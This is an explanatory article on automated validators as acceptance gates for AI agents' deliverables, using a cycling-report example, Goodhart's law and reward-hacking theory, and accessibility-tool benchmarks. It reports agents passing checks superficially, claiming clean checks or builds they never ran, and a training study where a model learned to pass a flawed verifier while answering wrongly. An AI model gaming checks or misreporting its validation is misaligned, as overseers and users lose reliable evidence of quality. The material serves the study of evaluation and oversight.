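# Automated validators as acceptance checks for AI agents' work, and how agents can pass them superficially

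## What automated validators check and how they are used as acceptance gates

An automated validator is a program that inspects work by fixed rules and returns a pass, a fail or a list of violations. Programmers have used validators for decades. A compiler rejects source code that breaks the language's grammar, and a linter lists suspicious patterns in code that may still run. Other validators check the format of data files, the accessibility of web pages or the entries in a reference list. People now also use all of these validators to check the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor, a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands) or a browser. The deliverable is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a code change, a website, a report or a data file. An acceptance gate is a point in a workflow that a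 deliverable passes only if the validators report no blocking violation.

Automated validators are appealing largely because they are fast. Samsonau (2026) points out in *sciwrite-lint* that a typical scientific paper has dozens of citations, and that a careful reviewer reads at most a handful of the cited works in full. A program can look up all of them in minutes and apply the same rule to each. But the rule only approximates what people need. For example, every image on a page can have a description and a blind reader may still be unable to follow the page.

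Suppose a city's transport office asks an agent for a short web report on cycling. The agent delivers a page with a photograph and a bar chart, a script that draws the chart, a data file with rider counts from four counting stations, and a list of five references. The report passes every validator at the gate but has three faults. Both images are described only as "image". One station's count for 2024 is given as 1,420, but the counter recorded 4,120. The report also claims that protected lanes raised ridership and cites a real paper that studied injuries and never measured ridership.

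| Part of the deliverable | Validator | What the validator examined | What it did not examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart script | Compiler or type checker; linter | Grammar, names, kinds of value; known suspicious patterns | Whether the chart answers the office's question |
| Data file | Schema validator | Field names, types, allowed values | Whether the counter recorded 1,420 |
| Web page | Accessibility checker | Whether each image has a description | Whether the description fits the image |
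| Reference list | Citation checker | Whether each work exists under that title and those authors | Whether the work supports the sentence that cites it |

None of these programs malfunctioned. Each verdict was correct by the validator's own rules.

### Schema validators

JSON is a plain-text format for structured data, and JSON Schema is a language for writing rules that a JSON file must follow. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines these rules as keywords. "Type" restricts a value to a kind of data, such as text or a number; "enum" restricts it to a fixed list; "minimum" and "maximum" bound a number; "pattern" requires text to match a search expression; and "required" names the fields that a record must have. The validator checks each part of the file against the schema's rules for that part and declares the file valid if every rule holds. It enforces only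 the rules in the schema, so if the schema omits "required", every field is optional.

For the cycling data, the schema might require one of four station names, a year between 2015 and 2025, and a whole number of riders between 0 and 50,000. The figure 1,420 passes these checks, and 4,120 would have passed too. The upper limit would have caught a count of 142,000, but no sensible range would accept one plausible count for a street and reject the other.

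*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future internet standard, sets this limit deliberately. It describes a schema as a grammar that divides all possible JSON documents into valid and invalid ones. A rule may use only the schema and the input to determine whether the input is valid. Checking a value against an outside source, such as the station's log, is possible but outside the draft's scope. Most rules also need no data from elsewhere in the same file, which keeps validation fast but means that a yearly total can disagree with the rows above it and still pass.

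The keyword "format" covers dates, email addresses and web addresses, but under the ordinary settings validators must leave its enforcement off by default. Even with full enforcement on, Wright and colleagues expect the validator to check only syntax, not to send an email or connect to the address. A correctly formed link is therefore valid even if the page it points to never existed.

### Compilers, type checkers and linters

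A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run. It parses the code according to the language's grammar, matches each name to its definition and, in many languages, checks that every operation receives the kind of value it needs. A type checker does this last check as a separate program. A pass means the code is well formed and, within the limits of the type system, free of certain mistakes, such as adding a date to a street name. The chart script in the cycling report passes because it reads a column of numbers and sends a list of numbers to a drawing function, and it would still pass if it read the column for the wrong year.

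Linters and other static analysers examine code without running it. A simple linter parses the code into a syntax tree and searches it for listed patterns, such as an unused variable, a comparison that is always true, or a password in plain text. More advanced analysers trace values along the possible paths through a program, for instance to find user input that reaches a database query unfiltered. Each finding usually comes with a rule name, a location and a severity.

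A linter finding is often weaker evidence of a mistake than a compiler error. Linters flag patterns that tend to accompany mistakes, but a particular match, such as an unused variable, may be harmless. The patterns are also general, so a linter can't check a project's own requirements, such as which parts of a program may call which others, unless somebody encodes them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a controlled study of coding agents that repair rule violations, observes that an agent reviewing its own change has to infer such requirements from the code.

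### Accessibility checkers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which set success criteria for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. Criterion 1.1.1 requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative, which a screen reader can read aloud. Tool makers cannot program a criterion like that directly, so they program narrower test rules. Each rule specifies which page elements it applies to and what conditions they must meet.

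W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name* is one such rule. It applies to every image that the page's code does not hide. The checker computes the image's accessible name, the text that assistive software receives, from the "alt" attribute or one of a few other places. The image passes if any text remains after the checker trims the spaces at either end. An image with no name also passes if the code marks it as decorative, though W3C notes that page authors can mark images this way by mistake.

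If any image fails the rule, the page does not satisfy criterion 1.1.1, but if every image passes, the criterion still "needs further testing". The image in the cycling report, for example, passes with only the word "image" as its description.

Another W3C rule, *Image accessible name is descriptive*, checks whether the name serves a purpose equivalent to that of the image. One of its failing examples is a W3C logo labelled "ERCIM logo", which would pass the non-empty rule. W3C also separates these checks for image buttons: *Image button has accessible name* does not cover whether the name is descriptive, which is checked in a separate test.

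Checking whether an image's text description is appropriate is hard to automate because the answer depends on the image's purpose on the page. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an airline's logo described as "red, white, and blue bird". The description reasonably conveys the logo's shapes and colours, but a person sees at once that it should have been the airline's name.

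*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) sorts accessibility violations into three types. Syntactic violations are missing or malformed elements, layout violations include poor colour contrast, and semantic violations are elements that are present but convey nothing useful. Established tools such as Axe and WAVE find syntactic and layout violations but miss semantic ones, such as the paper's example of an image with the description "image". The AccessGuru system checks for semantic violations by giving a large language model the page's code and a screenshot. This lets the checker cover more types of violation, but it replaces a fixed rule with a judgment that can be wrong. The system has to discard any element the model reports that is not on the page.

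W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* warns that evaluation tools "can not determine accessibility, they can only assist in doing so". According to W3C's *Understanding Test Rules for WCAG Success Criteria*, conformance depends only on the success criteria, not on the test rules. A page can therefore pass a gate that requires "no accessibility violations" without being accessible.

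### Citation checkers

A citation checker can test whether the cited work exists, whether the entry describes it correctly, and whether it supports the claim. Each of these checks is much harder than the one before.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes the existence check. If the entry has a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a work, the program checks whether it resolves, then fetches the registered title and compares it with the cited one. It scores their similarity by how many characters would have to change to turn one title into the other. A score of 85% or more counts as a match, and a score from 50% to 85% counts as a partial match. The program checks preprint identifiers in a similar way. If no identifier settles whether the work exists, it searches two large indexes of scholarly works, Crossref and OpenAlex. İlter distinguishes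 "not found" from "not checked" because a search that fails for technical reasons doesn't show that a work does not exist.

Other tools vary these checks. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) adds a third index, Semantic Scholar, and combines several similarity scores into one measure of confidence. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a workflow for people who mark computing dissertations, first checks whether each cited work exists, because that step alone catches most wholly invented citations. It then compares authors and venue to catch citations that mix real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors. Samsonau also looks for retractions and for entries whose identifiers lead to two different papers, an error language models often make.

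The injury paper in the cycling report passes all of these checks because it is a real paper and the agent copied its details correctly. But it lacks content support, meaning that it does not back the sentence that cites it. For this reason, Samsonau calls finding a reference in Crossref "necessary but insufficient". Of the seven tools and families of tools that Samsonau compares, six check whether a reference exists and only three check whether it supports the claim.

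Checking whether a cited work supports a claim requires the work's text and a program that can read it. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that extracts each sentence with a citation, retrieves the cited paper, locates relevant passages and has a language model choose between "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "not enough information". Retrieval is a serious obstacle, as the prototype obtained the full text for only 571 of 992 references (57.6%), with a success rate of 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy. In a trial on eight manuscripts, with 145 pairs of sentence and reference, the program's verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the program answered "partially supported" and the annotator answered "supported". A gate that accepted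 only "supported" would therefore reject many sound citations, and Mocan and colleagues leave the final assessment to the reviewer.

### Test suites

The check most similar to these validators is the test suite, a set of small programs that run the delivered code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test for the chart script might supply a file with three rows and check that three bars appear. Like a validator, a test suite automatically checks part of what matters. But because somebody wrote it for this particular program, it is usually a better check of whether the work serves its purpose than a general list of rules is.

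Much of the evidence on how far to trust an automatic pass comes from tests, because researchers have used them to measure coding agents on a large scale. SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from real software projects, counts an issue as solved when the project's tests pass. *Fixed or Deleted?* points out that many requirements on a code change have no test. People can see what the tests missed by reading the same changes and comparing their own judgment with the test results. Applying findings about tests to schema or accessibility validators requires some care. But if tests written for the task let bad work through, it would be surprising if generic checks on form did better.

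### How to measure a gate's errors

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false accept passes a deliverable that does not meet the need behind the gate, as happened with the cycling report, and a false reject turns away a sound deliverable. Some false accepts are also superficial passes, where the agent did what the validator measures without doing what the measure stands for. The word "image" in a description field is an example. The transposed digits in the data file look more like an ordinary slip that the schema validator could not detect.

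Validators can also be measured by their coverage, the share of real faults they detect, and their precision, the share of reported faults that are real. Both were low in İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models. An earlier version of the audit had labelled 939 citations as "phantoms". The re-audit traced 652 of them to real works that matched the citation, and none to a fabrication. Garbled text from PDF files had caused much of the problem. The improved program flagged 49 of 9,012 checkable references as candidate fabrications. Manual review of these and the program's "partial matches" found 13 fabrications, five of them among the 49. Precision for fabricated references was therefore about 10% and coverage about 38%. The program had classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works, and two fabrications carried the correct identifier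 of the paper they distorted. Coverage may have been lower still, since nobody manually reviewed the 8,645 references that the program had verified.

The escape rate is the share of accepted deliverables that turn out to be defective. It is what the person on the receiving end cares about, and it depends on the agent as well as on the gate. Let *d* be the share of deliverables that are defective on arrival, *c* the chance that the gate stops a defective one, and *r* the chance that it stops a sound one. Then:

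escape rate = *d*(1 − *c*) / (*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*))

A gate's escape rate, the share of accepted deliverables that are defective, may be low simply because the agent is careful. A gate that stops half of the defective deliverables and 5% of the sound ones has an escape rate of about 18% if 30% of the deliverables it receives are defective. If only 5% are defective, the same gate's escape rate is below 3%.

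A validator's chance of stopping a defective deliverable also differs from its coverage. If a report has three faults and the validator detects only one, the report still fails. Once the agent fixes that fault and resubmits, the report passes with the other two.

### Gate, feedback and reward

The simplest use of a validator is as a gate at the end of the work. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes one for code that a language model generates. It checks syntax, dependencies and whether the code matches the data schema, and it runs the code if sample data are available. Errors block the code, while warnings let it through with caveats. The paper's example report has the status "VALIDATED" but lists the runtime check as "false", presumably because no sample data were available. Anyone who reads only the status line would overestimate how much was checked.

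A workflow that uses validators as an acceptance gate has to run them itself, because an agent's own account of the results can be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) draws on 32 reviews of coding agents' work, and the most common problem, found in 13 of them, was overstated or unverifiable validation. Agents reported clean checks after explicit failures, or announced a successful build without having run one. The workflow can also include a held-out check, which is a test or validator that the agent can neither see nor run while it works.

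Developers also seem to want a person at the end of the process. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 171 users of coding agents who should do what. Of those who answered, 66% said the agent should be mainly or wholly responsible for implementing a change and checking it with tests and linters. But 86% wanted a human to make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship, and 73% wanted a human to define what counts as evidence that it works. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, so these figures can't be generalized to all developers. They do suggest that the person making the final judgment often relies on check results that the agent produced.

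Agents can also use validators for feedback while they work. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the agent writes code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and runs them again, because models are unreliable at finding their own errors by rereading. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes how type errors and static-analysis warnings enter the agent's working memory and guide its next action, often in summary because the raw logs are too long. *citecheck* (2026) offers reference checking as a service that writing agents can call, and Samsonau wants authors to run the checks again between drafts. In practice, a gate also provides feedback when the agent may resubmit. The analytics system, for example, sends rejected code back for regeneration together with the problems the validator found.

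The remaining use of a validator is as a reward in training. The model produces many attempts, the validator's verdict on each is converted to a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The check therefore affects all of the model's later work, including work that no gate inspects. Retries, feedback and training all push the model towards passing the check. As this optimization pressure grows, a pass becomes weaker evidence of quality. Scoring well on the measured objective without achieving the intended one is called reward hacking. For example, if the non-empty-name rule were the whole reward for image descriptions, the word "image" would always earn full marks, and training would not favor better descriptions.

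## Theory: why passing a partial check says less once work is shaped to pass it

### Limits that exist before any gaming

Bad work can pass a check even when nobody has tried to game it. Software testers call one basic cause the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound gate would therefore have no false accepts and a complete gate no false rejects, but in general no real oracle is both sound and complete.

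Testers make do with partial oracles. A crash is nearly always a fault, so a program can flag crashes without information about the software's purpose. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a known relation between outputs. If every rider count in the cycling report doubles, every bar in the chart should double in height. A script that plots the wrong year would still pass that test. Barr and colleagues conclude that when no automatic oracle is good enough, the last source of information is a human, who may know unwritten expectations and norms.

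Rice's theorem, from 1951, sets a different limit. It concerns semantic properties, which describe what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the property holds. So nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every script, whether it draws the right chart.

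Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular script is correct, and it doesn't apply to languages restricted enough to make the question decidable. The Wellesley College lecture slides *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) list restricted systems and conservative approximations as the practical answers. A conservative analyser approves a program only when it can prove the property and otherwise reports a possible problem, so it may reject many sound programs but never wrongly approves one on that property. Møller and Schwartzbach point out in *Static Program Analysis* that such an analysis can cover every possible execution, whereas tests can reveal errors but never show that there are none.

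The guarantee still covers only the specified property. Rice's theorem also has little to do with the faults in the cycling report. The schema validator missed the wrong count because it lacked the counter's log, and a better algorithm would not supply it. Such information tends to be hard to obtain. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly 150 verifiers for robot behaviour and found that the easier verdicts were to obtain, and the earlier and more often they came, the less a high score showed about the task.

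### What a pass is worth

Let *q* be the share of an agent's drafts that are good, *a* the chance that the gate passes a good draft, and *f* the chance that it passes a bad one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a draft is good once it has passed:

P(good given pass) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

The value of a pass is one minus the escape rate. Suppose *q* is 0.3, *a* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.1. Out of 100 drafts, 30 are good, and on average 28.5 of those pass. Of the 70 bad drafts, 7 pass. The value of a pass is therefore 28.5/35.5, or about 0.80.

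The check is useful because a pass raises confidence in a draft from 30% to 80%. A pass multiplies the odds that the draft is good by *a*/*f*, which is 9.5 here. If good and bad drafts passed equally often, a pass would carry no information.

A stricter gate can be worth some false rejects. If *a* fell to 0.85 and *f* to 0.05, 88% of the drafts that passed would be good, but the gate would reject three more good drafts in every hundred drafts it checked. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes an automatic critic for agents that operate graphical interfaces, recommends this kind of trade for training rewards, provided the critic still rewards enough good attempts for the model to learn from.

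Now suppose the agent may try again after each rejection, and that each new draft is independent of the last and just as likely to be good. The probability that an accepted draft is good is still 0.80, because the odds are the same for every draft. But every task now ends in an accepted draft, so among 100 tasks the number of bad accepted drafts rises from 7 to about 20, and the number of good ones rises from 28.5 to about 80.

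With retries, the chance that a passing draft is good stays at 0.80 only if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose the agent's drafts are good 55% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, and after one attempt a passing draft still has a 0.80 chance of being good. With unlimited retries, the hard tasks eventually pass as well, and two-thirds of their accepted drafts are bad. The overall chance that an accepted draft is good falls to 0.63.

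Feedback can make a pass even less informative. Suppose the agent uses the checker's error reports to revise its bad drafts until 60% of them pass, without making any of them good. With *f* at 0.6, the probability that a passing draft is good is only 0.40.

| Situation, per 100 tasks | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 28.5 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Independent retries until a pass, tasks equally hard | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
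| Independent retries until a pass, half the tasks easy and half hard | 63 | 37 | 0.63 |
| Revision that raises *f* to 0.6 and repairs nothing | 28.5 | 42 | 0.40 |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied retries with real models by generating at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted a solution if it passed the problem's original tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether it was correct. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those accepted. Retries cannot reduce that share, so a weak model could not match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts it made. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

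They also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. The formula helps to explain why. At 0.80, the odds that an accepted draft is good are about four to one, so another attempt is worthwhile as long as the penalty for a false accept is less than four times the value of a good result. On the hard tasks in the example above, the odds are one to two, so the penalty must be less than half that value. As the easy tasks pass and drop out, a growing share of the retries goes to hard tasks like these.

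### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it to control events. The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

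The regressional effect comes from ordinary selection on a noisy measure. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the highest scores tend to combine high quality with lucky errors, so true quality tends to be lower than the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest to handle, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score. The 0.80 above is a discount of this kind.

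Extremal effects arise when selection pushes work outside the range where people observed the relation between measure and goal. Among ordinary scripts, few linter warnings may well indicate a careful programmer, but a script with no warnings at all may contain hardly any code. A discount estimated from ordinary scripts would not help with such a script.

In the causal case, someone acts on the measure directly and breaks its connection to the goal. Web authors who care about blind readers tend to describe their images, so a description used to be some evidence of care. An agent that writes "image" in every empty description field removes that connection, even if it has no bad intent. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything more.

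In the adversarial case, a second party has different goals from whoever set the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Rewarding an agent for each pass during training resembles the bounty because it can strengthen behaviour that nobody had in mind when choosing the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. Long tails, where very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, make harm more likely. A worthless deliverable with a perfect score would have such a gap, and the harder an agent searches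 for high scores, the more likely it is to find one.

### Effort moves to what is measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a similar conclusion about employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They model a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who sees only imperfect signals of the results and pays more as those signals improve. In the main version of the model, the burden of work depends only on the worker's total effort, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

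They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes with it for attention. They also consider changing the job itself, either by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or by forbidding certain activities instead of paying for the alternatives. For an acceptance gate, the counterpart of a fixed wage would be to use the validator's verdicts as information but not train on them.

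Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. Quality has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort, with diminishing returns on each dimension. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the principal's real objective, which training has instilled to some degree. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than would be ideal.

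Suppose, for example, that a report has two equally important qualities, correct reference details and content support, and a validator measures only the details. Suppose also that the validator's evaluation accounts for half of the agent's motivation, and that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the details, although the ideal split is 50:50. Content support ends up 37% below its ideal level, but the sum of the two qualities falls by only 5%, so someone who looked only at overall quality could miss the drop in content support.

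The model assumes, though, that an agent that ignored the evaluation would divide its effort perfectly, so in the model the evaluation can only do harm. People use validators because unchecked work has faults, and a model that leaves out those faults can't show whether a validator does more good than harm.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that affect quality. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and twenty create at least 210. Unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the number of pairs, the share of aspects that is measured shrinks towards zero. But this argument counts every aspect equally and assumes that each one needs at least a minimum amount of resources to evaluate, whereas one test of the finished product may exercise many interactions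 at once.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, meaning a reward that training uses in place of the true reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such policies exist, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

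They illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms.

The main theorem is much stricter. It applies whenever the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never rank two points in an open region in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction,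 unless one is constant.

Suppose an agent can produce good work that passes a validator, bad work that passes, or bad work that fails. If the agent must always do the same thing, the validator never ranks a worse option above a better one, although it gives the first two the same result. If the agent can mix the options, the validator can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that produces good work 60% of the time and failing work 40% of the time has a pass rate of 60%. A policy that splits evenly between good work and bad work that passes has a pass rate of 100%, but only half of its work is good. The mixed case applies to language models because they choose their output by probabilities.

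The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies. They also stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, however unlikely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too restrictive, because only the true reward itself, up to scaling, would count as unhackable. It proposes using the term "reward hacking" only when the true reward falls below some threshold. For a validator, a natural threshold would be the quality of the agent's work before the agent had any contact with the check.

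### Training against a fixed verifier

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training leads to this kind of harm. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) uses a validator's verdicts as the training reward. Their analysis assumes a fixed verifier that gives only yes-or-no verdicts and accepts every correct answer, along with some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.

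Let *p* be the acceptance rate and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The rate of correct answers is then *p*(1 − *h*). Training raises *p*, but correctness falls if *h* rises enough to outweigh the gain. For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, 35% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 60%, correctness falls if more than about 42% of accepted answers are wrong.

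Two effects determine whether *h* grows. The first is hack bias. Wrong answers that pass contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The second is leakage from correct answers to hacks. The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, a model that learns to end with a well-formed answer may do so most easily with a wrong one. Leakage is negative if learning to do the task properly helps correct answers more than hacks. The share of hacks shrinks only if leakage is negative and stronger than the bias.

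The result therefore depends heavily on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In one set of simulations, correctness fell throughout training when half were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it first rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, both acceptance and correctness improved.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. By the end of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, of which 2.2% were correct. The researchers had built in the shortcut and trained the model on examples of it, so the result shows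 how strong the effect can be, but not how often it occurs.

The verifier's records could not have revealed the problem. Correct answers and hacks receive the same reward, so the prompts, answers, verdicts and parameters would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect hacks from this record alone, and that no method based on it can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. The proof allows any labelling of accepted answers as correct or hacked that fits the verdicts. Anyone who knows the task can rule out most of these labellings, but the verifier lacks that knowledge. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

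*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion because it models training with a verifier whose errors are random. It finds that accuracy rises towards 100% whenever *a* is greater than *f*, so a gate that passes 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones would still train the model in the right direction. When every wrong answer has only a 60% chance of passing, correct answers receive more reward on average. In Moya and colleagues' model, certain wrong answers pass every time and receive as much reward as correct ones.

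Experiments broadly support this distinction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both random error rates from 5% to 30% lowered a model's peak test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the effect of wrongly rewarding a particular behaviour depends mainly on how common the behaviour is at the start and how well it fits the real goal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, concludes that an error's rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. Of the 46 training studies it covers, 44 used Qwen models, and most tasks were mathematical. Still, the errors of schema validators and accessibility checkers are clearly reproducible, because their rules are fixed.

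### Why fixing reported faults can also help

An agent that fixes the faults a checker reports may also improve things the checker doesn't test. Suppose a citation checker tests whether a paper's title matches its identifier, but not whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for. The checker reports a mismatch, and when the agent opens the paper to correct the title, it notices that the paper is about injuries, while the claim is about ridership.

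Economists would call the two tasks complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes tasks as substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and as complements if it makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive their main results for substitutes, and the fixed budget in Wang and Huang's model has much the same effect. Both models therefore assume that tasks compete for effort, which is what makes measurement harmful. But an agent whose check fails may spend more steps on the task than it would have otherwise.

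By the pass-value formula, if revision raises *f* from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of good drafts would have to rise from 30% to about 72% to bring the pass value back to 0.80. That would be a large improvement for a side effect of revision. A smaller improvement could still be worthwhile. If revision raised the share of good drafts to 50%, the gate would accept 47.5 good deliverables per 100 tasks instead of 28.5, and 30 bad ones instead of 7. The pass value would be only 0.61 even though the agent's work had improved. The change would be a net gain only if the harm from a false accept were less than about 0.8 of the value of a good result.

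Theory does not determine how far revision moves *q* or *f*. To find out, researchers have to compare agents with and without access to the checker, and judge both groups' work by a standard the agents could not see.

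## Tests of the checkers on known faults: accessibility tools and static analysers

The value of a pass depends on how often the checker misses faults, and no formula gives that rate. Researchers can measure it by running the checker on work with known faults and counting how many it reports. Some researchers plant the faults themselves, and others ask experts to list the faults in existing work.

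### Web pages with known barriers

In early 2017 the accessibility team at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built a web page with 143 deliberate accessibility barriers in 19 categories, from images with wrong descriptions to flashing content without a warning (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). The team expected tools to miss some of the barriers. Of the ten tools it ran, Tenon reported the most barriers as errors or warnings (37%), while Google's developer tools found 17%. All ten tools missed the same 42 barriers (29%), including links marked only by colour and tables with empty cells.

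The team later added three tools. Its results page, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, last updated in April 2018, lists 142 barriers instead of 143. The team had described the first figure as the count "at the moment", so it probably dropped or merged one barrier later, a difference too small to affect any comparison. SortSite now came first with 40%, and the Nu Html Checker came last with 13%. The 29% of barriers that no tool caught is based on the original ten tools. Running three more on the same test page could have lowered that share but not raised it.

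At least one tool caught the other 71% of the barriers, but a gate built on any single tool would catch far fewer. The 71% also seems to include barriers that a tool only suggested a person should inspect. Counting these prompts changes the ranking, because the checker FAE's score rises from 28% to 50%, the highest of any tool, while SortSite's stays at 40%. A gate that used FAE and blocked only definite violations would catch 28% of the barriers, and somebody would have to follow up the prompts to reach 50%.

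Readers of the GDS post disagreed about how far to trust a page like this. Wilco Fiers, who works on W3C's test rules, objected that tool makers do not design for such unrealistic pages. Fiers added that a tool meant to run unattended has to avoid false alarms, so it will overlook more violations. Steve Green thought the scores were too high, because the page had no date pickers, tabbed panels or scripted form controls. In Green's experience, such components cause many of the serious faults, and tools handle them poorly.

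Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes a test on a more realistic site. In 2023 the company, which audits websites by hand, built a 31-page online shop from a standard commercial template. It removed the template's own accessibility faults and added 104 typical ones, at least one for each of the 47 WCAG criteria that apply to a shop. Six well-known scanners, including axe, each found between 4 and 11 of the 104 faults (3.8% to 10.6%) and raised between 2 and 474 false alarms. The scanner with 474 false alarms found the fewest real faults, and four of the six reported more false alarms than real faults.

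Evinced, which sells a competing tool, paid for this test, and Evinced and Equal Entry agreed to leave Evinced's product out. Equal Entry did not say which tool got which score, because most of the vendors' terms of use forbid published benchmarks, so readers can't use the results to choose a tool or easily check them.

Tests on naturally occurring faults gave similar results. Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, reviewed the home page of a popular site by hand, using three screen readers, and found 37 distinct failures under 18 criteria. Five free tools each found between zero and five. Roselli rated two of the failures critical. When a user doubled the zoom, the last menu item moved off the screen and could not be scrolled back, and on narrow screens a keyboard user could move behind the open menu without seeing where they were. None of the four tools that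 Roselli ran found either fault. Roselli worked alone and concedes that the review may have been too strict, but a second reviewer often removes three or four findings from such a list, which would barely narrow the gap.

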